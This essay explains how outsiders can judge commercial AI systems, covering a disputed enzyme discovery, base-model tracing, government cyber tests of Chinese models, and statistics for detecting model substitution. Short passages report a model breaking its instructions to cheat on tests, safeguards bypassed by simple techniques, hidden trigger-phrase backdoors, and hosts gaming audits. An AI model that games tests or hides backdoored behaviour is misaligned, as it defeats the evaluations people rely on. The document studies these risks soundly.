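# Judging whether a commercial AI system can be trusted when its developer controls the evidence

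## What an outsider has to judge and who holds the facts

A commercial generative AI system writes text, computer code or analysis on request. The company that sells it or gives it away does not disclose many details of how it was built. Buyers, regulators, courts, researchers and journalists sometimes have to decide whether such a system can be trusted, and the company that built it holds most of the facts they need. A dispute over a biological discovery in the autumn of 2026 depended almost entirely on facts of this kind.

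### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude family of AI models, announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). About 950 agents, copies of a model that work through a task on their own, had searched DNA data for 21 hours. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents started with over 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that make DNA by copying RNA. They narrowed these to 3,500 systems worth a closer look and wrote reports on 20 of them for human readers. One find, in viruses that infect bacteria, combined a reverse transcriptase with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind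 modern gene editing. Anthropic named the find ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases, but nobody yet knows what it does.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work, The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported. Mestre had first found the enzymes in 2022, but his team had published nothing about them. The team regularly used Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which collects what the two sides told The New York Times. "We were aware of these repeats more than one year ago," Mestre said, and he worried that "this information was used to train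 future versions of the models".

Mestre later told CNN that the two pieces of work were "essentially the same finding". He did not allege deliberate copying, and he said he could not show that his material had been used. According to Recul, he thought it more likely that the search had relied on human guidance and earlier science far more than talk of an "autonomous discovery" would suggest.

Anthropic answered that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system", that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team has no access to such transcripts. The first statement is compatible with everything Mestre said, since his work was unpublished. If the other two are true, his drafts did not reach the discovery through Claude being trained on user transcripts or the team reading them, which would resolve most of his concern.

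Mestre could largely prove who saw the repeats first by releasing dated drafts. To judge whether his drafts played any part in Anthropic's result, an outsider would need the list of what went into Claude's training and the log of who opened which conversations, and Anthropic holds both. The similarity of the two findings is weak evidence that they did. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems", and Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that earlier studies had identified the enzyme at the centre of ART. In *AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验*, a report for China's Science and Technology Daily, 张 (2026) cites the chief scientist of Resolution, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, as saying that agents can keep beating scientists to results using accumulated public knowledge alone. Independent rediscovery is common enough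 in science that it has to be the first explanation to consider here.

Anthropic did publish some evidence about how the search went, in a technical report whose six authors all work for the company. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) cites session transcripts in which Claude examined the DNA directly and recognised the unusual repeats. It traces this behaviour to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. This is decent evidence that the model noticed the pattern in the data it was examining. It is weaker evidence that the model hadn't learned about the repeats in training, because a model that had might also inspect the sequence and spot them.

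The same technical report partly supports Mestre's suspicion about human direction. According to the announcement, the scientists' involvement was limited to "the initial prompt and the lab work". Bot Mutiny points out that the report describes a first phase that ran "without human intervention" and a second in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". On this account, the agents flagged the system unaided, but people steered more of the later work than the announcement indicated. A reader could learn this only because Anthropic chose to publish both documents.

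One route remains that neither side could publicly rule out. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026), a summary of a report in Science, notes that a promise not to train on conversations need not rule out other processing, such as analysis of conversations in bulk with the names removed. In a small field, a handful of people asking about the same unusual enzyme could stand out. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but an outsider who wants to exclude it has to take the company's word. Even an outsider who reads the contract closely has to trust that the company keeps to it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster was in the same position earlier that September, after OpenAI announced a solution to a problem he had been working on with the help of OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI said that its own investigation had ruled out any influence.

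### Trust and trustworthiness

*Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that Mestre said he would stop using Claude altogether. Others became more careful. 张 reports that Sandra Laurentino, who studies reproductive epigenetics at the University of Münster, now uses AI only to check code for errors, and first replaces variable names with generic labels so that the code reveals nothing about her experiments. Samuel Mehr of the University of Auckland forbade students to upload protected information to commercial language models.

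These are facts about trust, the confidence people place in a system. Trustworthiness is whether the system, or the company behind it, deserves to be relied on for a stated use. One can change without the other. Trust in Claude fell among some biologists in those weeks, although nobody had shown that Claude mishandled anything. Equally, a million contented users would not have shown that it was safe to give it an unpublished thesis. Surveys and sales figures measure trust, so they are poor evidence of trustworthiness.

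Mehr's rule may still have been rational. He reasoned that handing over intellectual property is very risky when one cannot determine what the other party will do with it. Someone who could lose four years of work has good reason to hold back if they cannot check a promise, even one that is probably true. For a low-stakes use, such as tidying code with anonymous variable names, the same unverified promise may be good enough. This is why the definition includes "for a stated use".

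It also matters whether the judgement is about the model, the product or the company. Whether Claude reads a DNA sequence correctly is a question about the model. What happened to Mestre's drafts after he put them into his private account is a question about the product, including its storage, settings and terms of service. Whether Anthropic's denials are accurate, and whether it would correct them if they turned out to be wrong, are questions about the company. A favourable answer about one does not carry over to the others. An excellent model can run inside a product that keeps data too long, and a scrupulous company can sell a model that invents references.

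### How a commercial system is put together

Building a model starts with training data, which is mostly text and code but also includes images and more specialised material. A program works through the data and adjusts billions of internal numbers, the model's parameters, until the model predicts well what comes next in a passage. The finished model can sometimes reproduce passages, but it does not store the data as files, so even someone with all of Claude's parameters could not simply search them for Mestre's dissertation.

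A company does not have to do all of this itself. It can start with an existing model, called a base model, and spend its money on training it further. In further training, the model learns to follow instructions, refuse certain requests or write good code. It learns from worked examples, people's ratings of its answers and tasks with checkable results.

The safeguards around the model, which include filters on its inputs and outputs and monitoring for misuse, can change what a customer gets. When Anthropic sold Claude Fable 5, a forerunner of its current Fable models, its safeguards passed some requests to a different model, Opus 4.8. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that, according to Anthropic, Fable 5 handled 95% of cases in the company's testing without rerouting. In the remaining cases, a test of Fable 5 would have been little help in judging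 the answer the customer received.

The model then has to be hosted, meaning run on someone's computers, and reach its users through a product, which may be an app, a coding tool or a feature of another company's software. The product adds its own standing instructions, tools and rules about storage. The enzyme agents, for example, were instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, running inside software that let them work unattended. "Claude discovered" is shorthand for what the model, that software, the opening prompt and the scientists achieved together.

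A single model can be offered under many such arrangements. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a scheme that stores the data used to detect misuse in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. It listed seven products and platforms that would support the scheme, including services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Who can read a customer's conversations may therefore differ between customers of the same model.

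The companies involved have different roles, and one company may have several.

| Role | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Developer | The organisation that trained the model or changed it substantially by further training |
| Deployer | The organisation that puts the system to use with customers, patients, staff or the public |
| Host | The company whose computers run the model and return its answers |

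If a hospital offers patients a chatbot that uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the hospital is the deployer, Amazon the host and Anthropic the developer. Each has different legal duties and knows things the others may not. The hospital knows its own instructions to the chatbot and the complaints it has received, while Anthropic knows the training data.

How much an outsider can find out depends on their access to the system. Black-box access, which Mestre had like any other customer, only allows sending inputs and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. White-box access is full access to the parameters and internal activity, including the ability to train the model further. Anthropic's staff needed access to the model's internal activity to find the signals that respond to repeated DNA. Documentary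 access covers information about the system, such as its training data, methods, internal test results and incident records. Mestre needed documentary access to answer the question, and questioning Claude could not replace it.

With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, though the training data and methods may stay secret. For especially sensitive work, Research POP mentions running such a model on one's own machines. This gives a scientist much more control over where drafts go, but it does not reveal what data the model was trained on or whose it was.

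Companies have good reasons to withhold some of this. Training methods are expensive to develop, and a rival could copy them from a description. Conversation logs contain other customers' secrets, so Anthropic could hardly have answered Mestre by publishing them. A detailed description of a misuse filter would help people get around it. The law protects some of this information as trade secrets, which are pieces of information that have value because they are not generally known and that their owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A refusal to disclose information can be convenient for a company without meeting that legal test.

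### What disclosure can cure

Secrecy is only one reason an AI system may be hard to judge. In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, separated three forms of opacity. She was writing about spam filters, credit scoring and search engines, years before commercial chatbots, but the distinction has lasted well.

One form of opacity is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. Another is a lack of technical literacy, where the information is available but the person looking at it cannot understand it. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, compares this to a motorist who opens the bonnet and cannot make sense of what is there. The last form comes from the model itself, because machine learning optimises over an enormous number of dimensions at once and the result may not break down into steps that even an expert can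 understand.

Disclosure removes the first kind of opacity, at least for whoever receives the information. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025), which proposes a related classification, uses the word "shallow" for opacity that comes from power structures. The word fits technically, since ending this opacity requires no new science, but commercial resistance can be considerable. Overcoming a lack of literacy requires disclosure plus someone competent to interpret what is disclosed. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman draws a similar line. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), discussing his work, notes that governments and judges can use experts to deal with one kind of opacity, whereas what he calls "natural opacity" is inherent in some deep learning methods.

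Disclosure does little about opacity of that last kind. Even if a company published every parameter of a model, everyone, including its own engineers, might still be unable to say exactly why the model gave a particular answer. Testing can help, though. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes the view that one can establish that a black box is reliable without understanding how it works, much as doctors relied on aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. But tests show reliability only under the test conditions, so an outsider needs to know how those compare with the conditions of use. That information is often secret, a problem that disclosure could solve.

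The enzyme dispute involves two of these forms. Secrecy hides whether Mestre's drafts were in the training data, but a competent inspector with access to the records could check. If the drafts were absent and the access logs were clean, his concern would be all but answered. If they were present, somebody would have to work out whether those few documents among billions had affected what the agents noticed, which is a harder problem. Disclosure could therefore clear Anthropic more easily than it could prove it at fault, which gives a company in that position a reason to want an independent check.

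### The questions in order

An assessor who starts with the last of these questions, as many buyers do, ends up answering the others by assumption.

1. Who made the system, whose base model does it rest on, and who hosts and deploys it?
2. Is the model that answers the one the seller named, or has someone substituted a different or degraded one?
3. What access does the assessor have, and which conclusions can that access support?
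4. What has the developer published, for instance in a system card (its report on a model's testing, limits and safeguards), and what has it left out?
5. Where a company refuses to disclose something, does a genuine trade secret justify the refusal?
6. Could a test settle the point while both sides keep their secrets?
7. If another organisation has evaluated the system, what access did it have, who paid, and who decided what the report would say?
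8. Who is responsible if the system causes harm and one party holds the evidence?
9. Given what is still unknown, is it reasonable to rely on the system for this particular use?

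## Finding out who made the system, and what the name tells you

The name on a product usually belongs to the company that sells it. That company may have trained its own model, rented access to someone else's, or taken an open-weight model and trained it further. To find out which, an outsider has to trace the system from the deployer to the host, then to the developer and the base model, and no single document covers the whole chain.

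### Following the paperwork

The contract is the place to start because it identifies the company that is liable to the buyer if the system fails. It should also state who stores what users type, in which country, and whether anyone may train AI models on it. Some contracts mention only "third-party AI providers", in which case the buyer can ask for their names and for notice of any change. The buyer is most likely to get both before signing.

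Many business products also come with a subprocessor list, which names the outside companies that handle customers' personal data for the seller. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to get the customer's authorisation before it brings in another processor, so many sellers publish these lists. They are useful for identifying hosts but can leave out the developer, because a company whose open-weight model runs on somebody else's computers receives no data.

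Licence notices can help identify who made a system. The common MIT licence allows almost any use as long as copies of the software include the copyright notice. But a company that keeps a model on a server and sells its answers may never hand out a copy, so its customers may never see the notice.

System cards and model cards sometimes state which base model a system uses. The Beijing company Z.ai opens its model card for *GLM-5.3*, an open-weight model, by stating that it "uses the same base model as GLM-5.2". A system may be built on another model even if its card doesn't mention one, so it is safer to ask the seller in writing whether it trained the model from scratch, and to make the answer a term of the contract.

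Technical traces come last because collecting them takes some skill and may breach the terms of service. They include the addresses a product contacts, the model identifiers in its network traffic and the wording of its error messages. Asking the model who made it is the weakest method, because models pick up other models' names from their training text and a seller can instruct a model to give any name. Statistically comparing the model's answers with those of a known model gives much better evidence.

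### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor is a coding tool from the American company Anysphere, which investors valued at $29.3 billion. In March 2026 the company launched Composer 2, a model for writing software, and called it "frontier-level coding intelligence". The announcement did not name the base model. According to the technology site VentureBeat, a developer who posts on X as Fynn identified it within hours. Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between an application and the internet and shows what passes through. One outgoing request contained the model's identifier: `accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`.

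Most of the chain is visible in that string. Anysphere is the account holder. "kimi-k2p5" is Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup whose backers include Alibaba and Tencent. "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, and "0317" is probably a date. The layout suggests that the host is Fireworks AI, an American company that hosts models and labels its customers' models this way.

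"So composer 2 is just Kimi K2.5 with RL," Fynn wrote. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president for developer education, confirmed the connection within hours but disputed the "just". Robinson said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing and Cursor's own training for the rest. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, acknowledged that leaving Kimi out of the announcement had been a mistake, and Cursor promised to name the base model next time. Moonshot replied that it was proud to see Kimi provide the foundation, and added that Cursor had obtained the model through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI.

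Cursor is a developer as well as a seller, because it changed the model substantially. Moonshot made the base model, Kimi K2.5, Fireworks AI is the host, and a bank that gives the tool to its programmers is a deployer. VentureBeat notes that Kimi K2.5 has a modified MIT licence and that Cursor may not at first have met its attribution requirements. Moonshot has said the use was authorised, so a dispute over attribution is unlikely.

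An identifier is only a label, and Cursor could have chosen a different one. This one was convincing because Cursor had no reason to invent a link to a Chinese model it hadn't mentioned in its announcement, and because both companies then confirmed the link. Interception is unreliable as a general method. Cursor had blocked it in the previous model, Composer 1.5, and quickly blocked it in Composer 2 as well. Anyone who tried it a little later would have found nothing, and might have concluded that Cursor had built the model alone.

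VentureBeat suggests that Cursor kept quiet because its valuation depends on being seen as an AI research company, and because a Chinese base model is awkward with government and corporate customers. Both reasons are inferences, though plausible ones. The discovery didn't make the product any worse. Cursor reports that Composer 2 scored 61.3 on an in-house coding test, against 44.2 for Composer 1.5, and knowing the base model doesn't change those scores. But customers learned that Moonshot had chosen an unknown part of the training data, that a licence applied, and that other people's tests of Kimi K2.5 were somewhat relevant to the tool they were using.

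Sometimes a developer temporarily withholds its name. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a model called Ox Alpha that became popular on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Z.ai later confirmed that Ox Alpha was its GLM-5.3 Flash. Until then, a firm with a rule about which developers it would deal with could not apply it to Ox Alpha. Nobody should send confidential material to a model whose developer is anonymous.

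### What a developer's name is evidence of

A name is useful when it leads to facts about how the company has behaved. Z.ai placed the coding ability of GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, roughly between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks, one in science and one in mathematics, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). But on its own unpublished software test, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Two benchmarks are a small sample, but an assessor could reasonably start to treat Z.ai's individual scores as reliable and its comparisons with other companies' models as generous to its own. A company's record also includes how it behaves after a mistake. Cursor, for example, left out something its customers would have wanted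 to know, then confirmed it within hours of being caught.

An assessor can also use the name to work out the company's incentives. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, and by July the market valued it at about $65 billion, on 2025 revenue of $105 million. A company in that position has a strong motive to publicise flattering comparisons. Honest companies have that motive too, so it is weak evidence that any particular claim is false, but it is a good guide to which claims to check first. An investor's stake, such as Alibaba's in Moonshot, also matters if it gives the investor power over the company's decisions. That depends on voting rights and board seats, which a list of investors doesn't show.

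Jurisdiction matters most for data. China's National Intelligence Law obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work, and the American CLOUD Act lets US authorities compel American providers to hand over data stored abroad. A company can only hand over data that it holds, so the host's name usually matters more than the developer's. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, receives the text that people type into its own app, but it receives nothing from a hospital that runs its open-weight model on the hospital's own computers. Some effects of jurisdiction remain wherever the model runs. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025, it reported censorship as well as security shortcomings, and moving a model to another country's servers does not undo what it learned in training.

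The last thing to ask about a named developer is whether it can repair a fault. A developer that controls access to its model can watch for misuse, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. It permanently loses those options if it releases the weights openly, as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Users then have a model that nobody can change or retire without their agreement, but they also don't get repairs automatically. If Moonshot corrected a flaw in Kimi K2.5, Composer 2 would still have it until Cursor dealt with it.

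### What people feel about the name

People also react to a name before they know anything about the company's record. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst isolated that reaction in an experiment published in July 2026 as *The persuasive power of large language models…*. They studied 403 adults from a sample built to match the US population by age, sex and ethnicity, and randomly introduced each participant to either "DiscoveryAI", from a new American company, or "ZhengheAI", from a new Chinese one. Both were fictional, and everyone actually talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the system's quality could not explain any difference between the groups.

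Participants rated how far they agreed with one of two claims: that some government surveillance is necessary for national security, or that social media makes people stupid. The chatbot then argued against their position for three rounds. Before the conversation, the researchers measured functionality trust, which is confidence that a system is competent and useful, and human-like trust, which concerns its benevolence, integrity and intentions.

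Participants shifted their views substantially in every condition. Labelling the chatbot as Chinese made no reliable difference to how far they moved, how often they conceded a point or how much they argued back, although the researchers had predicted that it would make the chatbot less persuasive. Equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is too small to matter, largely supported this result. The label's only reliable effect was to lower human-like trust before the conversation began, while functionality trust stayed the same.

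Americans were therefore warier of the Chinese chatbot's motives, but it persuaded them just as much. The setting was artificial, with a single short debate, an unfamiliar company and no private data or money at risk. Graduates were also overrepresented, at 53.1% of the sample against 36.8% of the population. A purchasing department might well react more strongly to the word "Chinese". Still, the result is a reason to doubt that labelling a system's origin protects users much by itself.

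In China a domestic name can be an advantage. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, June 2026) surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both a domestic AI product, such as DeepSeek, and a foreign one, such as ChatGPT. It distinguished cognitive trust, a judgement of competence and reliability, from affective trust, an emotional bond and a sense that the system means well. People with more confidence in their country's governing institutions had stronger affective trust in DeepSeek and judged its competence more favourably. DeepSeek's advantage was weaker among people with less confidence in those institutions.

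This correlation comes from a sample that leaned towards young students, who answered between February and April 2025. Unlike the American participants, these users were comparing two different systems, so some of the gap may reflect real differences in quality. Many Chinese users also reach ChatGPT through virtual private networks or unofficial copies of its interface, so some may have been rating a different model. But DeepSeek's reliability doesn't depend on what a user thinks of the government, so ratings driven by that opinion aren't evidence of trustworthiness.

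### What CAISI found when it tested Chinese models

Tests are a better guide than either reaction, and CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has run several. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found the American models ahead, according to GovConExec's *NIST Review*. Two months later it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, and in April 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models.

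The latest model in the series is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched on 14 August 2026. Z.ai released the weights about two weeks later, after security partners had examined the model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. "Cyber-capable" here means good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software.

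CAISI's July report on the preceding model, GLM-5.2, shows how such a comparison works. The centre downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran them on its own cloud servers. It reached the American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, through cloud services. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
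| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 | n/a |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hard security puzzles) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 32 (estimate) |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, unpublished) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 43.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing bugs in public software) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 73.6 |
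| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 90.4 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 97.1 |

The five models score almost the same on science and mathematics, partly because the tests have become too easy to separate them. On building attacks, GLM-5.2 scored about half as much as GPT-5.5. CAISI combined such results using item response theory, a method from school testing. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, then looked for older models with an ability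 similar to GLM-5.2's. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. On cyber tasks, which CAISI analyzed separately, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 of February 2026.

A single ability score is convenient, but it assumes that the same tasks are hard for every model. If a model is excellent at mathematics and poor at security, its average describes neither ability well, which is a good reason to look at the separate cyber result and the individual scores.

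The findings on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step, it never refused. It answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. But none of the publicly known attacks for hijacking an AI agent, such as instructions hidden in an email, worked against it.

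In July CAISI also tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, together with the British institute. Their main exercise, described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the best American models averaged step 28.5. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way through, so the results are evidence about small, badly protected networks. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in this assessment and 21.4% in CAISI's earlier report, so differences of two or three points don't mean much.

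### A government grading its rival's products

All of these figures come from an agency whose government is competing with China over AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its official description of the centre, lists tasks that include assessing "adversary" systems, guarding against foreign regulation of American technology and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. This is a conflict of interest, but it could bias cyber scores in either direction. Low scores for a Chinese model would make American developers look better, while high ones would strengthen the case that Chinese open-weight models are dangerous.

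Bias could enter more easily through choices about the testing, such as which models to compare and under what conditions. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower the results. This is a sensible way to measure the most a model can do, and CAISI disclosed it, but the table therefore compares GLM-5.2 with versions of the American models that ordinary customers can't use. Other choices helped Z.ai. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings and, for the mathematics tests, a prompt Z.ai had supplied. Without that prompt, scores were 5–10% lower.

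The best answer to the objection is that others have run their own tests. UK AISI gave GLM-5.2 70 narrow cyber tasks and found it comparable to Opus 4.6, the same model CAISI had picked. On longer simulated attacks it looked more like the older Opus 4.5, which puts GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the leaders. The research group Epoch AI estimates a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai reports a similar jump in its model card.

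None of these confirmations is perfect. Britain and Japan are American allies, and UK AISI works with CAISI. But Z.ai has no reason to favour the American government, and its figures support the same conclusion. GLM-5.3 is very likely a large step up in cyber capability, since otherwise these sources would all have to be wrong by coincidence. The evidence on its safeguards comes from fewer sources. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64–100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so a test by someone without a competing product would be stronger evidence.

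### What open weights make checkable

All this checking was possible because Z.ai had published the weights. An evaluator can download them without anyone's permission, keep a fixed copy and run it with known settings. The developer cannot tell that a test is under way or adjust the model halfway through. Evaluators also learn things the first tester didn't look for. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 could carry out multistage attacks, but that in separate tests it broke its instructions to reach correct answers. A model that cheats can seem more capable than it is, which is a reason for caution about every score in this area.

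UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot had released the weights, and the way it was hosted limited them to a selection of their cyber tests. The results for American models in CAISI's table also depend on access from the developer. An outsider with enough computing power can repeat the GLM-5.2 results, but would need Anthropic's cooperation to repeat those for Opus 4.8 with its safeguards off. The Chinese scores are therefore easier to verify, even though critics might suspect the comparison of favouring American companies.

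Open weights still leave a lot unknown, especially what data the model was trained on. If that data included the questions in a public benchmark, a high score may partly reflect memorisation. CAISI built PortBench and kept it unpublished to avoid this problem. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 19 points on PortBench but by only 12 on the public SWE-Bench Verified. Some memorisation could explain the difference, but it could equally be because PortBench is harder.

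The weights don't settle whether a model was trained on another model's answers, a practice called distillation, either. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 may be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai, the model's developer, did not respond to Axios. Similar answers would be weak proof, since AI-written text is now common online and any developer may have collected some of it. Z.ai holds the training data records that could settle the question.

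Hidden behaviour is even harder to detect. Someone could train a model to act normally until it receives a secret phrase, and testers who don't know the phrase could run thousands of tests without triggering the behaviour. Tests of downloaded weights also don't cover the developer's own online service, which may add filters or run a different version. CAISI did not test Z.ai's service and warned that results there might differ.

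Developers can publish more than weights. VentureBeat points to two models from the chipmaker Nvidia, Nemotron 3 Super and Nemotron-Cascade 2, that come with their training datasets and reinforcement learning recipes. Outsiders can search the data for benchmark questions or another model's answers.

Testing an open-weight base model gives only limited evidence about a product built on it, such as Composer 2. Anyone can download and test Kimi K2.5, the base model for Composer 2, but Cursor says about three quarters of the computing came afterwards. Training at that stage can change a model a great deal. Z.ai attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2, including scores more than twice as high on exploitation tests, to further training of the same base model. A bank that wants to know how safely Composer 2 handles its code therefore has to test Composer 2 itself.

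## Checking that the model served is the model named

A test result applies to the model that gave the answers. A company that buys "GLM-5.2" from an online host can rely on CAISI's scores only if the host runs the same weights that CAISI downloaded and runs them in much the same way as CAISI did.

A host can save money by running a smaller model from the same family as the one named. It can also run the right model but quantise it, storing each parameter in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which saves memory at some risk to quality. The developer may update a model without changing its name, or a router may pass requests to a cheaper model when the servers are busy. Any of these changes can affect only some requests, so that most answers are genuine.

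Model substitution means serving a different or degraded model under the advertised model's name. It needn't be fraud. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a host may reroute requests simply to balance its load. But customers can only allow for changes they know about, such as the rerouting Anthropic disclosed for Fable 5.

The easy checks don't work well. When Cai and colleagues asked models about their own size or precision, fewer than 5% of the answers were right. Benchmarks are little better at detecting quantisation. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% at 8-bit. A host that recognises benchmark questions can also send those to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one.

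### What the auditor tests

Let P_spec(y|x) be the probability that the advertised model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_actual(y|x) the same probability for the service. Models choose their words partly at random, so one odd answer proves little, and the auditor has to compare the two distributions. The hypothesis of an honest host is that P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for every prompt of the kind the auditor cares about. The alternative is that they differ for at least some prompts. If the host sends a share q of requests to another model, the customer sees a mixture:

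P_actual = (1 − q) P_spec + q P_alt

A test can wrongly flag an honest host (a false alarm) or miss a real substitution. Its power is the probability that it detects a substitution when one has occurred.

### How many queries it takes

Suppose the advertised model answers "yes" to some question 70% of the time, and the auditor knows this figure exactly. The substitute answers "yes" 50% of the time. The auditor uses a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power. If the service answers "yes" with probability p, the number of queries needed is about

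n = [(1.96√(0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84√(p(1 − p))) / (0.7 − p)]²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Full substitution makes p equal to 0.5, and 44 queries are enough. If the host swaps only a tenth of requests, p is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68, and the auditor needs about 4,165.

| Share of requests swapped | "Yes" answers expected | Queries needed |
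| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 50% | 44 |
| 50% | 60% | 172 |
| 25% | 65% | 676 |
| 10% | 68% | about 4,165 |
| 1% | 69.8% | about 412,500 |

The number of queries needed grows roughly as 1/q², where q is the share of requests swapped. The swap moves the "yes" rate by 0.2q, while the random error in the measured rate falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of queries. Detecting a gap a tenth as wide requires an error a tenth as large, which takes a hundred times as many queries. If the auditor also has to estimate the 70% rate by sampling, even full substitution takes about 93 queries for each of the two rates being compared.

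With a better question, the number of queries needed can grow much more slowly as q, the share of queries the substitute answers, shrinks. If half of the substitute's answers were ones the genuine model never gives, a single such answer would prove substitution. Three queries would then detect full substitution with at least 80% probability, and 32 would do the same for substitution in a tenth of queries, so the number needed grows only as 1/q.

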